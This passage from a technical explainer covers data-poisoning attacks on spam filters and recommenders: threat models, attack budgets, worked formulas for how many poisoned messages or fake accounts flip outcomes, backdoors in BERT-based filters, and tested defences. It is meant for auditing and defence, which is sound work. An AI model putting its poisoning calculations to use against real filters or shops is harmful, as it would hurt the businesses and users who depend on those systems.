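# Small coordinated data-poisoning attacks on recommenders and spam filters, and how to audit where training data came from

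## What data poisoning is and how to count an attacker's budget

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. Any system is vulnerable if it learns from data that outsiders can add or change, such as email that people report as spam, star ratings in a shop, labels from crowd workers, wiki articles, or web pages. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the earliest known attack to 2006, when researchers misled a system that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. The first attack on a spam filter followed in 2008.

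An attacker usually does not have to break into a system to poison its training data. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out that outsiders can seldom reach an existing training database but can often supply new data to it. Services that collect malware samples from the web, for instance, train on whatever arrives. *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008) describes the retraining loop that makes this possible. A learner trains on labelled examples to produce a classifier, the classifier judges new examples, and the learner adds those examples to its training set the next time it retrains. This procedure assumes that past and future data come from the same source and look alike, which may no longer be true when an attacker writes part of the data.

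Poisoning differs from evasion, which means fooling a model that has already been trained. A spammer who swaps suspicious words for harmless ones may get a message through, but the filter still treats everyone else's mail as before. Poisoning changes the filter itself, so it affects messages the attacker never sent, and the effect lasts until someone retrains the filter without the bad examples.

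### What a spam filter and a recommender learn from

A statistical spam filter learns from words and labels. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. SpamBayes splits each training message into tokens (roughly, words) and counts how many spam messages and how many ham (legitimate) messages contain each one. A token's raw score is the fraction of spam that contains it, divided by the sum of that fraction and the fraction of ham that contains it. If the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and "invoice" occurs in 50 of the ham and 5 of the spam, its score is 0.09, close to the ham end of the scale. Adding 100 messages that contain "invoice" and are labeled spam raises the score to 0.67, which makes genuine invoices look more like spam. The filter then smooths these scores,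 combines up to 150 of the most telling ones, and sorts the message into ham, unsure or spam.

Collaborative filtering recommends items to a person from the recorded behaviour of other people. The recommender learns from a table with a row for each user, a column for each item, and star ratings, clicks or purchases in the cells. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual ways of using this table. One finds people whose rows resemble yours and suggests what they liked, and the other suggests items whose columns resemble those of items you already chose. With either method, an account that buys ten well-known crime novels and one obscure one adds a little evidence that crime readers want the obscure one. An attacker creates such evidence by opening fake accounts. The fake users in *PORE* (2023) either promote chosen items or make recommendations worse in general,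 and those in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) can also push a competitor's products off people's recommendation lists.

### Three questions about any attack

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, classify attacks by three questions. Does the attacker influence training, or only probe a finished model? Does the attack cause misses, where something harmful gets through, or false alarms, where the system rejects something legitimate? Is the aim one target or everything? The answers are independent of one another, which gives eight classes. Four of them involve training, and for a spam filter they look like this:

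| | One target | Everything, or a broad class |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | Innocent-looking mail repeats the words of one planned spam message, so that the filter later lets that message in | The same, but the attacker has many variants of the spam and needs only one to get in |
| False alarms | Spam full of a rival bidder's company and product names makes the rival's bid disappear | Spam full of ordinary vocabulary makes much of the legitimate mail disappear |

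For a recommender, the nearest equivalent to the distinction between misses and false alarms is whether the attacker wants an item shown more or less.

The terms have changed since 2010. Barreno and colleagues call every false-alarm attack an availability attack, including the one that hides a single bid. NIST uses that name only for poisoning that makes the model worse in general, and calls an attack on a few chosen outputs an integrity attack. NIST's division is more useful to an operator because it reflects what monitoring can detect. An availability attack in NIST's sense usually shows up in routine accuracy figures. A targeted attack may hardly move those figures, because it changes the output only for one chosen item, message or group. The same is true of a backdoor, a behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

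### Writing the threat model

Barreno defines a threat model as a profile of the attackers that describes their motivation and capabilities. For a system that learns from data that outsiders supply, the threat model must specify who can add data, which fields they control, what they know, what they want, and how often the model retrains. It should be written down before anyone makes an estimate, because each of these details changes the result.

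The contamination assumption in Nelson and colleagues' 2008 spam paper is a good pattern to copy. It assumes that the attacker can send mail that the victim will train on. The attacker writes the body of each message but not its header, and the mail always enters training as spam. The table compares this with the threat model in *IndirectAD*.

| | Spam filter (Nelson and colleagues) | Recommender (Mao and colleagues) |
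|---|---|---|
| Who can add data? | Anyone who can send the organisation mail | Anyone who can open accounts, up to 0.1% of the user base |
| Which fields do they control? | The message body | Which items each account clicks on or buys |
| Who sets the label? | The organisation, and always as spam | Nobody: the click or purchase is itself the signal |
| What do they know? | Anything from the language of the mail to the full text of one expected message | Part of the platform's data, but not its algorithm |
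| What do they want? | Legitimate mail, or one particular message, out of the inbox | One item in front of as many target users as possible |
| When does the model retrain? | Periodically, for example weekly | The tests train once, with the fake accounts already in the data |

The restriction on labels gives only weak protection. An organisation that retrains on all its mail also trains on the attacker's messages. Labelling by hand doesn't keep them out, because reviewers will correctly mark them as spam. Even a filter that retrains only on its own mistakes may be exposed if the attacker can write messages that it misclassifies.

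Some systems also let attackers choose the labels. A Google spokesperson told the Daily Dot that Gmail relies on machine learning "powered by user feedback", and that feedback labels the messages. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reported from Google's anti-abuse work that spammer groups were flagging large amounts of spam as "not spam" to throw off the Gmail filter, with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Barreno and colleagues had already worked out that control over labels makes it easier to get spam through later, but adds little for an attacker who only wants to block legitimate mail. The threat model for a filter with a "not spam" button therefore needs to assume that attackers control labels as well as text.

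Barreno and colleagues advise that it is better to overestimate an attacker's knowledge than to underestimate it. One reason to follow this advice is that attackers can learn from published data. The attacker in *IndirectAD* does not know the recommender's algorithm, but Amazon and Steam have released parts of their datasets for research, and the attacker trains a stand-in model on data of this kind.

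The document should also cover timing, because mail that prepares a filter to accept a coming spam campaign is wasted unless the filter retrains on it before the campaign starts. Operators have from the time data arrives until the next retraining to inspect it.

### Count, share and cost

The attack budget is how much the attacker can put into the training data. It can be stated as a count (of messages, accounts, labels, or documents), as a share of the training data, or as a cost, and the same attack can look very different under each measure.

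An attacker's share of the training data depends on whether it is counted in messages or in tokens. Nelson and colleagues found SpamBayes practically useless after 101 attack messages were added to 10,000 ordinary ones, which is 1% of the messages. But each attack message carried a word list of up to tens of thousands of entries. At 204 messages, or 2%, one version of the attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail together, or 86% of the tokens in the training set. At 1% of messages, it would still be about three quarters. The long lists let one message affect the scores of many thousands of words at once, but they don't give any single word extra weight, because SpamBayes counts the messages that contain a word and not its repetitions.

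Recommender studies mostly measure an attacker's budget in accounts. Mao and colleagues calculate that on a platform with one million users, 1% is 10,000 accounts and 0.05% is 500. Earlier research had put the requirement above 1%, so it was reasonable to doubt that anyone would run enough accounts to attack a large platform. *IndirectAD* had a measurable effect at 0.05% on public benchmark datasets. One of them, MovieLens 1M, has only about 6,000 users, so 0.05% is three accounts. The figure of 500 is converted from the percentage, and no one tested it on a platform of that size. It holds only if an attack's effect still depends on the attacker's share of accounts as a system grows. For one kind of backdoor in language models, the number of poisoned documents, about 250, mattered more than their share of the training data.

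Papers also use different denominators. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) defines attack size as fake users divided by the original genuine users, so a 5% attack makes up 4.8% of all accounts after the attack. The choice hardly matters for small attacks, but when half of all accounts are fake, the attack size is 50% as a share of all accounts and 100% as a share of genuine users.

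An attacker's small share of the whole system can also hide a large share of the part under attack. Suppose a new product has 40 genuine ratings on a platform with a million users. If ten fake accounts each rate it once, they make up 0.001% of the users but 20% of the product's ratings. Which percentage better reflects the danger depends on how the model uses the data, but an operator who records only the smaller one won't notice the problem.

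Accounts are also limited in number and cost money. The attacker in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) has *m* fake users, each of whom rates the target item and at most *n* others, so the budget is *m* accounts and up to *m*(*n* + 1) ratings. With 500 accounts and 30 other items each, that is 15,500 ratings. Many platforms cap how many accounts one device or internet address can register, which raises the price of each account, though attackers can still get them. According to Bursztein, the industry's wide use of such limits is a major reason black markets in accounts and addresses exist. An attack that uses fewer accounts is cheaper but can still be detected. Mao and colleagues say their attacker would still face registration costs, bot detection and fraud checks, none of which their main results measure.

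### Why coordination matters

Coordinated contributions only appear to be independent. Attackers usually make them through fake accounts that they control but that pass as independent people. Security papers call a set of these accounts Sybils. Coordination doesn't require fake accounts, though. In 2017, a group of users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's ranking in the app stores. A group like that could consist entirely of real people with one account each, and identity checks would not stop it.

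Averaging more ratings reduces random error because independent errors cancel, but it doesn't reduce the effect of an attacker who controls a fixed share of the ratings. If raters typically differ by about one star, the average of 100 independent ratings is off by about 0.1 star, and the average of 10,000 by about 0.01. But if one person controls a tenth of the ratings and gives five stars to a product that everyone else rates three on average, the average rises to 3.2, whether there are 100 ratings or 10,000.

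Majority voting fails faster. Suppose five crowd workers label each example, the majority wins, and each worker errs one time in ten, independently of the others. The majority is then wrong about 0.9% of the time. If one person holds two of the five accounts and votes for the wrong label with both, a single mistake among the other three makes the majority wrong, and the error rate rises to 27%. With three accounts, that person chooses the label. An operator therefore needs to know how many separate people cast the votes. If each person votes through at least one account of their own, the number of accounts gives only an upper bound on the number of people.

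### A worksheet

A later estimate requires the quantities below, illustrated with an invented company whose mail filter trains on the last four weeks of mail. Poisoned examples accumulate for as long as the system keeps them, so a weekly number that looks harmless can grow into a sizeable share of the training data.

| Quantity | Example |
|---|---|
| Genuine examples in the training set, *n* | 10,000 messages |
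| Time between retrainings | 1 week |
| Time an example stays in the training set, *w* | 4 weeks |
| Accounts or addresses one attacker could hold, *k* | 10 |
| Examples each can add per week, *e* | 15 messages |
| Attack count, *A* = *k* × *e* × *w* | 600 messages |
| Poisoning share, *A* / (*n* + *A*) | 5.7% of messages |
| Largest size of one example | No limit on message length |
| Cost: *k* × price per account, plus labour | Close to nothing for free mail addresses |
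| Fields and labels the attacker controls | Message body; the label is always spam |
| Genuine examples that bear on the output at risk | 40 messages from one supplier |
| Change in output that counts as harm | One lost bid, or 5% of ham out of the inbox |

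## Estimating how many messages change a spam filter

In the worksheet above, one attacker could get 600 messages into the invented company's training data. Whether that is enough to change the filter depends on how the filter uses word counts to classify a message. SpamBayes is a good example because its formulas are public and Nelson and colleagues measured attacks on it. BogoFilter and the learning part of SpamAssassin use much the same method and differ mainly in how they split a message into tokens.

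### From word counts to a verdict

The raw score *p*, as explained earlier, compares the fraction of spam that contains a token with the fraction of ham that does. For a word seen only once it is always 0 or 1, so SpamBayes smooths it:

*f* = (*s* × *x* + *n* × *p*) / (*s* + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of training messages that contain the token, *x* is the score the filter assumes for a token it has never seen, and *s* is the weight of that assumption. If *x* is 0.5 and *s* is 1, a token that occurs in one spam message and no ham messages scores 0.75 instead of 1.

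To score a new message, SpamBayes ignores tokens that score between 0.4 and 0.6 and keeps up to 150 of the others, choosing those furthest from 0.5. It combines their scores with Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent statistical tests, to get two numbers between 0 and 1. *H* is close to 1 when the tokens' scores are high, and *S* is close to 1 when they are low. The message score is (1 + *H* − *S*) / 2, so it is near 0.5 when the evidence conflicts.

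By default, a score of up to 0.15 means ham, a score above 0.9 means spam, and anything in between is "unsure". Users can change both thresholds. Nelson and colleagues consider ham marked unsure nearly as bad as ham marked spam, because the user must either check a second folder or sort the doubtful mail by hand.

### How far one word moves

Take a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and add 101 attack messages that all contain the same three words and all enter training as spam. The words start with identical raw scores but end up far apart:

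| Word | Ham with the word | Spam with the word | Score before | Score after | Attack messages needed to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "meeting" | 2,000 | 100 | 0.048 | 0.09 | 3,167 |
| "contract" | 100 | 5 | 0.048 | 0.51 | 97 |
| "flange" | 20 | 1 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 20 |

The attack raises the fraction of spam that contains each word by about two percentage points. It changes the spam scores of rarer words more, because this increase is small compared with the 40% of ham that contains "meeting", about equal to the 2% that contains "contract", and five times the 0.4% that contains "flange".

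The last column comes from setting the two fractions equal. If *h* ham and *b* spam messages contain a word, and the training set has *N*<sub>H</sub> ham and *N*<sub>S</sub> spam messages, the number of attack messages that brings the word to 0.5 is

*K* = (*N*<sub>S</sub> × *h* − *N*<sub>H</sub> × *b*) / (*N*<sub>H</sub> − *h*)

For a rare word in a balanced training set, this is roughly *h* − *b*, so the attacker has to send about as many messages as there are ham messages with that word, however large the rest of the training set is. The worksheet's company has 40 messages from one supplier. If the supplier's name appears in all of them and in no spam, 41 attack messages bring the name to 0.5. The attacker can send 150 a week, and the full budget of 600 brings the name to 0.93.

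Smoothing gives little protection against this, because the attacker's own messages count towards *n* and make the filter rely more on the raw score. With *x* at 0.5 and *s* at 1, the smoothed score of a word that had never appeared in any mail, perhaps a new customer's name, rises from 0.5 to 0.995 after 101 attack messages.

A whole message can change from ham to spam even when many of its words only become neutral. Suppose a legitimate message has ten telling words, five that behave like "contract" and five like "flange". Before the attack its score is practically 0. Afterwards the first five fall into the band that SpamBayes ignores, so they no longer count as evidence of ham, and the other five point to spam. The message scores 0.97, well above the spam threshold. (This leaves out smoothing, which would hardly change the result.)

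### Attacks on all legitimate mail

Each word's score is independent of the others, and raising a word's score never lowers a message's score. Nelson and colleagues therefore reasoned that an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail does best by putting every possible word into each attack message. They simulated this ideal attack and attacks using two word lists a real attacker could get: an English spelling dictionary of 98,568 words, and the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.

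Their mail came from the TREC 2005 spam corpus, which has 39,399 ham and 52,790 spam messages and draws on email from the energy company Enron. They measured the damage by ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the mail into ten parts, then training the filter on nine parts plus the attack messages and testing it on the tenth, until each part had been tested. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the Usenet list caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of ham. The spelling dictionary did less damage because it lacks the slang and common misspellings found in real mail.

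Barreno repeated the tests for his thesis with inboxes of 2,000 and 10,000 messages and with spam making up 50%, 75% or 90% of the mail. Neither inbox size nor the proportion of spam changed the results much. This fits the formula for *K*. In a larger inbox, more ham messages contain any ordinary word, so the attacker needs proportionally more messages, and their share of the inbox stays about the same. A supplier's name is different because a company that gets more mail doesn't necessarily hear from that supplier more often. An operator should therefore estimate the share of messages needed for attacks on ordinary vocabulary, but the number needed for attacks on rare names.

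The 1% figure also depends on the attack messages being very long. Suppose the company trained on no more than 1,000 different words from any message. The attacker would then need 90 messages to include the Usenet list once, and 9,090 to include every word 101 times, which is nearly half of the resulting training set. Even then, "flange" would only reach 0.64, because about 9,000 of the attack messages don't contain it and make it look rarer in spam. A cap doesn't stop the attack, because an attacker who knows which words matter could use a much shorter list, but an attacker who doesn't know would need many more messages.

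*A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2018) tested attack messages of ordinary length on a simpler word-counting filter (naive Bayes), trained on 8,000 ham and 7,977 spam messages from the TREC corpus. Each attack message was as long as a randomly chosen real spam message, but its words followed the frequencies found in ham. The filter's accuracy started to drop rapidly only after about 20,000 attack messages, more than the entire original training set. It dropped sooner when the attack used only words more common in ham than in spam. The two experiments used different filters, so the gap between 101 and 20,000 messages is not due to length alone. Still, applying the 1% figure to another filter requires checking how much of a long message that filter trains on.

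### Attacks on one expected message

A targeted attack needs fewer words because the attacker only has to cover the vocabulary of one message, such as a rival's bid. Nelson and colleagues chose 20 legitimate messages at random as targets and simulated partial knowledge by letting the attacker correctly guess each word of a target with a fixed probability. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words and sent 300 attack messages, 60% of the targets were no longer classified as legitimate. When the attacker guessed half the words and sent 100 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time.

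Partial knowledge works because words in the attack messages rose sharply in score, while the words the attacker missed fell only slightly. They fell because the filter's training data now included a little more spam without them.

These results are less certain than the ones for word lists. Nelson and colleagues call 300 messages 16% of the original training mail, but 300 is 6% of 5,000. Both 6% and 16% are among the attack sizes they list for this experiment, so the mistake could be in the count or in the percentage. Barreno's thesis, finished a month after the paper, doesn't settle it:

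| | Paper, April 2008 | Thesis, May 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox in the 300-message test | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Stated share for 300 messages | 16% | 16% |
| Actual share | 6% | 3% |
| Targets misclassified with 100 messages against an inbox of 5,000, half the words known | 32% | Nearly 100% |

The last row is the more serious conflict. Barreno averages over 200 runs but doesn't explain why his result is so much higher. Until someone repeats the experiment, an operator should assume that 100 messages can be enough. Operators can easily check this on their own mail by copying the filter, adding 100 spam-labelled messages that contain half the words of a past bid, retraining, and seeing how the filter classifies the bid.

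### Defences tested on these attacks

Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. The first, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message before the filter trains on it. They randomly drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages, trained SpamBayes with and without the candidate message, and counted how many more validation messages the filter got wrong when the candidate was included. They averaged the result over five such draws. The small training set makes a harmful message's effect visible, because one message added to 20 is almost 5% of the training data, while one among 10,000 would make no visible difference.

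Nelson and colleagues ran RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven versions of the word-list attack, 15 times each. Every attack message reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cutoff between these values catches every attack message and rejects no ordinary spam. But the test was small, and they call it preliminary.

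RONI failed against targeted attacks. A message full of a rival bidder's product names affects how the filter treats a bid that hasn't arrived yet, so tests on the validation mail may not reveal the damage. Including past mail from important suppliers in the validation set might help, but Nelson and colleagues did not test this. RONI also tests one message at a time, so it can miss the joint effect of many messages. An operator with provenance records can test everything from one source together. Miller and colleagues add that RONI needs clean, labelled mail at the start. If the original training set already contains the attack, the operator has no clean filter to compare with.

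The other defence moves the two thresholds. The word-list attack raises the scores of both ham and spam, so spam may still score higher than ham even when both score too high for the default thresholds. Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on half of the mail, scored the other half, and used those scores to set new thresholds. For each possible threshold, they counted the spam below it and the ham above it, and calculated what share of these errors was spam. They placed the lower threshold where that share was 5% or 10% and the upper one where it was 95% or 90%. No ham went to the spam folder at any size of attack, and only a moderate amount was marked unsure. But almost all spam was also marked unsure, even in the 1% attack, so users would have to sort most of it by hand.

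Miller and colleagues separate the attack from the rest of the spam instead. Their filter describes spam with two sets of word frequencies rather than one. In retraining, one set starts from known spam and the other from the new messages that look most like ham. A fitting procedure then divides the spam-labelled mail between the two sets, and the filter discards the set whose messages mostly resemble ham. The filter uses a statistical test that penalises extra complexity to determine whether it needs the second set. When the attack arrived during retraining, accuracy stayed around 90% with up to 100,000 attack messages. When the attack was already in the original data, the method did about as well as the plain filter against small attacks and much better against large ones. The method relies on the attack messages looking like ham in general, so it may miss a message that looks like ordinary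 spam but also names one supplier.

An attacker who expects screening can also design poisoned examples that pass it. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh and Steinhardt (2018) raised the error rate on an Enron spam dataset from 3% to 24% by adding 3% poisoned data. They placed the poisoned examples close together so that none looked like an isolated outlier, and searched only among examples that common anomaly detectors would accept.

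The damage from 3% poisoning also depends on the data. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) compares the Enron data with images of handwritten ones and sevens. At 3%, known attacks work on the Enron data but have little effect on the digits. With screening, the digits withstand even 10%. The study attributes the benefit of screening mostly to tighter limits on how extreme a poisoned example can be in the direction that affects classification. A cap on message length is a crude limit of the same kind, since an email with 90,000 different words is about as extreme as a training example can get.

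### Getting spam delivered

The attacks so far make the filter treat legitimate mail as spam. Getting spam into the inbox is much harder if the attacker's messages always enter training as spam. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, found a way but thought it impractical. He sent his filter spam messages that each contained a single made-up word. Each message raised the total spam count, so the words in real spam appeared in a smaller fraction of all spam and their scores fell. He needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered, or about 3,400 per delivered message. The filter also became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. Deleting rarely seen words from its database would undo the attack.

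The estimate is very different if the attacker controls the labels. In *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters*, Roychoudhury and Veldanda (2023) put a backdoor into a filter built on a small neural network. They added a fixed sentence, styled like a quotation at the end of an email, to a tenth of the training spam and relabelled those messages as ham. Judging by the size of the dataset, they changed about 73 messages, or 2% of the training mail. The filter then accepted between 99% and 100% of spam containing the sentence, while filters trained on clean data accepted 12% or 25% of the same spam, depending on the sentence. Accuracy on ordinary mail stayed at about 98%, so routine tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

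Roychoudhury and Veldanda considered a dishonest supplier that provides a small business with training data or a finished model. A "not spam" button gives outsiders some of the same power, because they can send spam to accounts they control and report it as legitimate. The four large campaigns against Gmail that Bursztein described show that spammers consider this worth trying, but not how many false reports it takes to change how Gmail classifies a message. No experiment on a smaller system can supply that number. An operator with a "not spam" button has to measure the number for its own filter by adding false reports to a copy of the training data.

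### Filters built on language models

In *SpamDam*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested poisoned reports on a newer type of filter, built on BERT, a 2018 language model. They trained it on 76,577 spam text messages that people had posted on Twitter and Weibo from 60,941 accounts. Anyone can add to such a collection by posting a complaint about spam. They assume an attacker has hundreds of accounts and no knowledge of the filter, and consider it realistic for the attacker to supply up to 5% of the spam reports.

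Reporting random harmless messages as spam had little effect. With 5% false reports, the filter caught 97.9% of spam, down from 99.5%, and false alarms did not increase. False alarms rose, from 6% of legitimate messages to 26%, only when half the spam reports were false.

An attack on one brand was far more effective. Li and colleagues inserted a well-known company's name into harmless messages and reported them as spam. When they poisoned 1% of the spam reports, or about 640 messages judging by the size of their training set, the filter flagged up to 54% of harmless messages that contained the name. Its overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. In another version, they added the name to real spam, which human reviewers would correctly approve as spam. This version also worked well when a small share of reports was poisoned, and it affected overall accuracy even less.

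The 54% may not hold for a better filter. Li and colleagues trained theirs on only about 7,700 legitimate messages and nearly 80,000 spam ones. Even without poisoning, it flagged 71% of the legitimate messages in a test set made up largely of ordinary tweets. For the first version of the attack, they chose harmless messages from those the clean filter accepted, so its tendency to flag legitimate messages does not account for the whole effect. Still, a filter with that tendency may take less poisoning to change. They also trained a filter on more balanced data, which cut the false alarms on the same test to under 1%, but they did not try the brand attack on that filter.

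Later work has not filled this gap. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, report that filters built on BERT and GPT-2 are susceptible to data poisoning. But their poisoning test trains a filter on one collection of messages and tests it on another, without adding any malicious examples. A drop in accuracy shows that the filter performs poorly on unfamiliar mail, not how many malicious messages an attack needs. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, repeats the finding that relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate makes filters clearly worse, but it also gives no number that an operator could use. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) studies how many poisoned examples an attack needs when a company fine-tunes a language model, which is how a general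 model would be turned into a mail filter, but its subject is backdoors in general.

The length limits of these filters suggest that short phrases are a greater concern than long word lists. Tang and Li's filters use only the first 32 tokens of a message, and Li and colleagues set a maximum length of 80. These limits would remove nearly all of a 90,000-word list before training, while a brand name or a fixed sentence would fit easily.

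### Applying the figures to a large mail provider

Large providers use far more than the words in a message. Google describes Gmail's filter as a combination of machine learning and rules, and says that it catches spam made of images, emails with hidden content, and mail from newly created domains. In the SpamBayes example above, the poisoned message scored 0.97 on its text alone. Adding five header tokens that the attacker could not affect, each still scoring 0.048, lowers the score to 0.24 and changes the label from spam to unsure. The finding that 1% of messages can ruin a filter therefore applies mainly to filters that use only text. Almost all the evidence for it comes from the mail of one company, Enron.

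A provider can also give less weight to reports from people it has little reason to trust. The formula for *K* still works if you add up the weights of the attacker's messages instead of counting them. If a report from a new account has a tenth of the usual weight, an attacker using new accounts would need about 410 messages, instead of 41, to neutralise the supplier's name. Reports from old or stolen accounts would still have full weight, so the worksheet needs a separate line for each kind of account an attacker could get.

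Personal filters can raise or lower the estimate. According to TechRadar's *Google is building the ultimate spam-killing AI*, Gmail learns from clicks on "report spam" and adjusts its filter to each user's preferences. False reports that affect only the reporter's own filter cannot harm anyone else. But a filter that learned mainly from one person's mail would have few legitimate messages containing any given name, and a handful of attack messages could outnumber them.

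Targeted attacks on a large provider are hard to notice. TechRadar reports Google's figure that Gmail wrongly treats 0.05% of legitimate mail as spam, which is 500 out of every million legitimate messages. If an attack hid another 40, making up all of one supplier's mail, the rate would rise to 0.054%, and nobody watching the total would notice. That supplier's own error rate would rise from near zero to 100%, so a provider has to track false alarms by sender to find the hidden messages.

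## Estimating how many accounts change a recommender

A spam filter starts to treat a rare word as a sign of spam once the attack messages containing it outnumber the legitimate ones. Attacking a recommender is similar, except that the promoted item has to compete with other items. To enter someone's top ten, it must outscore the item that would otherwise come tenth, so the number of fake accounts needed depends on that item's score. The number also depends on how the recommender calculates scores. Some recommenders count the users that two items share, while others learn a vector, a short list of numbers, for every user and every item.

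### Counting shared users

Cosine similarity is a common way to measure how far the users of two items overlap. If *U*<sub>i</sub> is the set of people who used item *i*, then

similarity(*i*, *j*) = |*U*<sub>i</sub> ∩ *U*<sub>j</sub>| / √(|*U*<sub>i</sub>| × |*U*<sub>j</sub>|)

The result is 0 if the items share no users and 1 if they have exactly the same users. Dividing by the sizes of both groups of users keeps a very popular item from looking similar to everything else.

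Suppose a shop shows a short list of similar items next to a popular item with 1,000 users. The attacker's target has 40 users and shares 5 of them with the popular item. A rival in the last place on the list has 300 users and shares 60. The attacker opens accounts that each use both the target and the popular item:

| Fake accounts | Target's similarity to the popular item | Rival's similarity to the popular item |
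|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.109 |
| 22 | 0.107 | 0.108 |
| 23 | 0.110 | 0.108 |

With 23 accounts, the target takes the rival's place. This number is the same whether the platform has ten thousand users or ten million, because the calculation doesn't use the total number of users. The popular item's size doesn't change the number either, because it affects both similarities equally.

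For a target with *t* users, *c* of them shared with the popular item, and a rival with *r* users, *s* of them shared, the attacker needs more than

*k* = (*q* − 2*c* + √(*q*² + 4*q*(*t* − *c*))) / 2, where *q* = *s*² / *r*

In the example *q* is 12 and *k* is 22.4. Changing one thing at a time shows what matters:

| Situation | Fake accounts needed |
|---|---|
| The example above | 23 |
| The target is new and has no users | 13 |
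| The rival shares 120 users with the popular item instead of 60 | 67 |
| The rival has 3,000 users and shares 600 | 144 |

A new item needs fewer accounts than one with 40 genuine users, because most of those 40 ignored the popular item, which counts as evidence against a connection. Operators can remove this advantage by requiring a minimum number of shared users before recommending an item. The last row shows that platform size can matter indirectly, because rivals on a larger platform tend to have more users and so are harder to overtake. Operators can therefore look for exposed items in parts of the catalogue where the last item on a recommendation list has few users.

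The attack works only if the accounts use both items. If 23 accounts used only the target, its similarity to the popular item would fall from 0.025 to 0.020.

### Learned vectors

Matrix factorisation gives each user and each item a vector. To predict a user's interest in an item, it multiplies their two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Training adjusts the entries until the predictions fit the recorded ratings or clicks. The entries often correspond to tastes, although nobody assigns them a meaning.

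In a model whose vectors have only two entries, crime and cookery, a crime reader might have the vector (1, 0) and a cookbook (0, 1), so the reader's predicted interest in the cookbook is 0. An attacker opens accounts that each choose several crime novels and the cookbook. Because of the novels, the model treats these accounts as crime readers. Training then raises the cookbook's crime entry to fit their choice of the cookbook, and the model starts showing it to genuine crime readers.

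How far the entry rises depends on what the model learns from items that people ignore. WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation for clicks and purchases, treats an ignored item as weak evidence of no interest. If *k* fake crime readers chose the cookbook, *N* genuine ones did not, and a click counts *w* times as much as a non-click, the crime entry settles near

*wk* / (*wk* + *N*)

This estimate leaves out regularisation, a penalty that keeps the numbers small, and assumes that the users' vectors stay fixed. When *w* is 40, adding 23 fake accounts raises the cookbook's score to 0.48 if there are 1,000 genuine crime readers, but only to 0.08 if there are 10,000.

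The same formula also lowers the scores of genuine crime novels that only a small part of a large audience has read, so a large platform isn't necessarily safer. Under these assumptions, the cookbook overtakes a novel once it has more fake crime readers than the novel has genuine ones. If the twentieth novel on the list has eight genuine readers, nine fake accounts are enough to overtake it. Real models have many more entries and also adjust the users' vectors, so this is only a first estimate.

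### Hand-made and optimised profiles

Researchers have called attacks with fake profiles "shilling" since *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) tested them on a large set of movie ratings. Each fake user gives the target a top rating and gives other films unremarkable ratings, near either the average of all ratings or each film's own average. The attacker needs to know only these averages. Lam and Riedl asked whether the effect depends on the algorithm, the item under attack, and whether the system predicts ratings or recommends items. The last distinction matters because an attack could raise a film's predicted rating by a full star and still leave it far below the films that users are shown. Later studies therefore usually report the hit ratio, the share of real users who get the target in their top 10 or 20.

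*Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang, Gong and Cai, 2017) describes attacks on systems that work much like the shop above. The data is a graph in which each item has a view count and links to the items people visited with it. Yang, Gong and Cai thought YouTube and Amazon were probably using such systems. If a site also counts visits from people who have not signed in, its operator should state the attack budget in visits instead of accounts.

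An attacker needs little inside knowledge to fake co-visits. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares what earlier methods require, and for fake co-visits it lists only the recommendations shown for each item, which anyone can read on a public site.

Attacks on matrix factorisation started from the opposite assumption, that the attacker knows everything about the learner. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016), an optimisation procedure searches for the fake ratings that best serve the attacker's goal and still resemble normal behaviour. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) describes how this goal can vary. An attacker who wants to make the system useless maximises the total change in its predictions for items people have not rated.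 The attacker can also combine this goal with promoting particular items and choose how much weight each gets. Li, Wang and colleagues concede that complete knowledge seems extreme, but argue that assuming it is useful for testing a system against a highly motivated attacker.

Later attacks targeted recommenders built on neural networks. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Huang, Mu and colleagues attacked NeuMF, which combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. Their attacker trains a copy of the recommender and adds fake users one at a time. The copy predicts which other items each fake user would like, and the attacker adds the top predictions to that user's profile. The attacker avoids using the same items too often, so the target item becomes linked to many parts of the catalogue.

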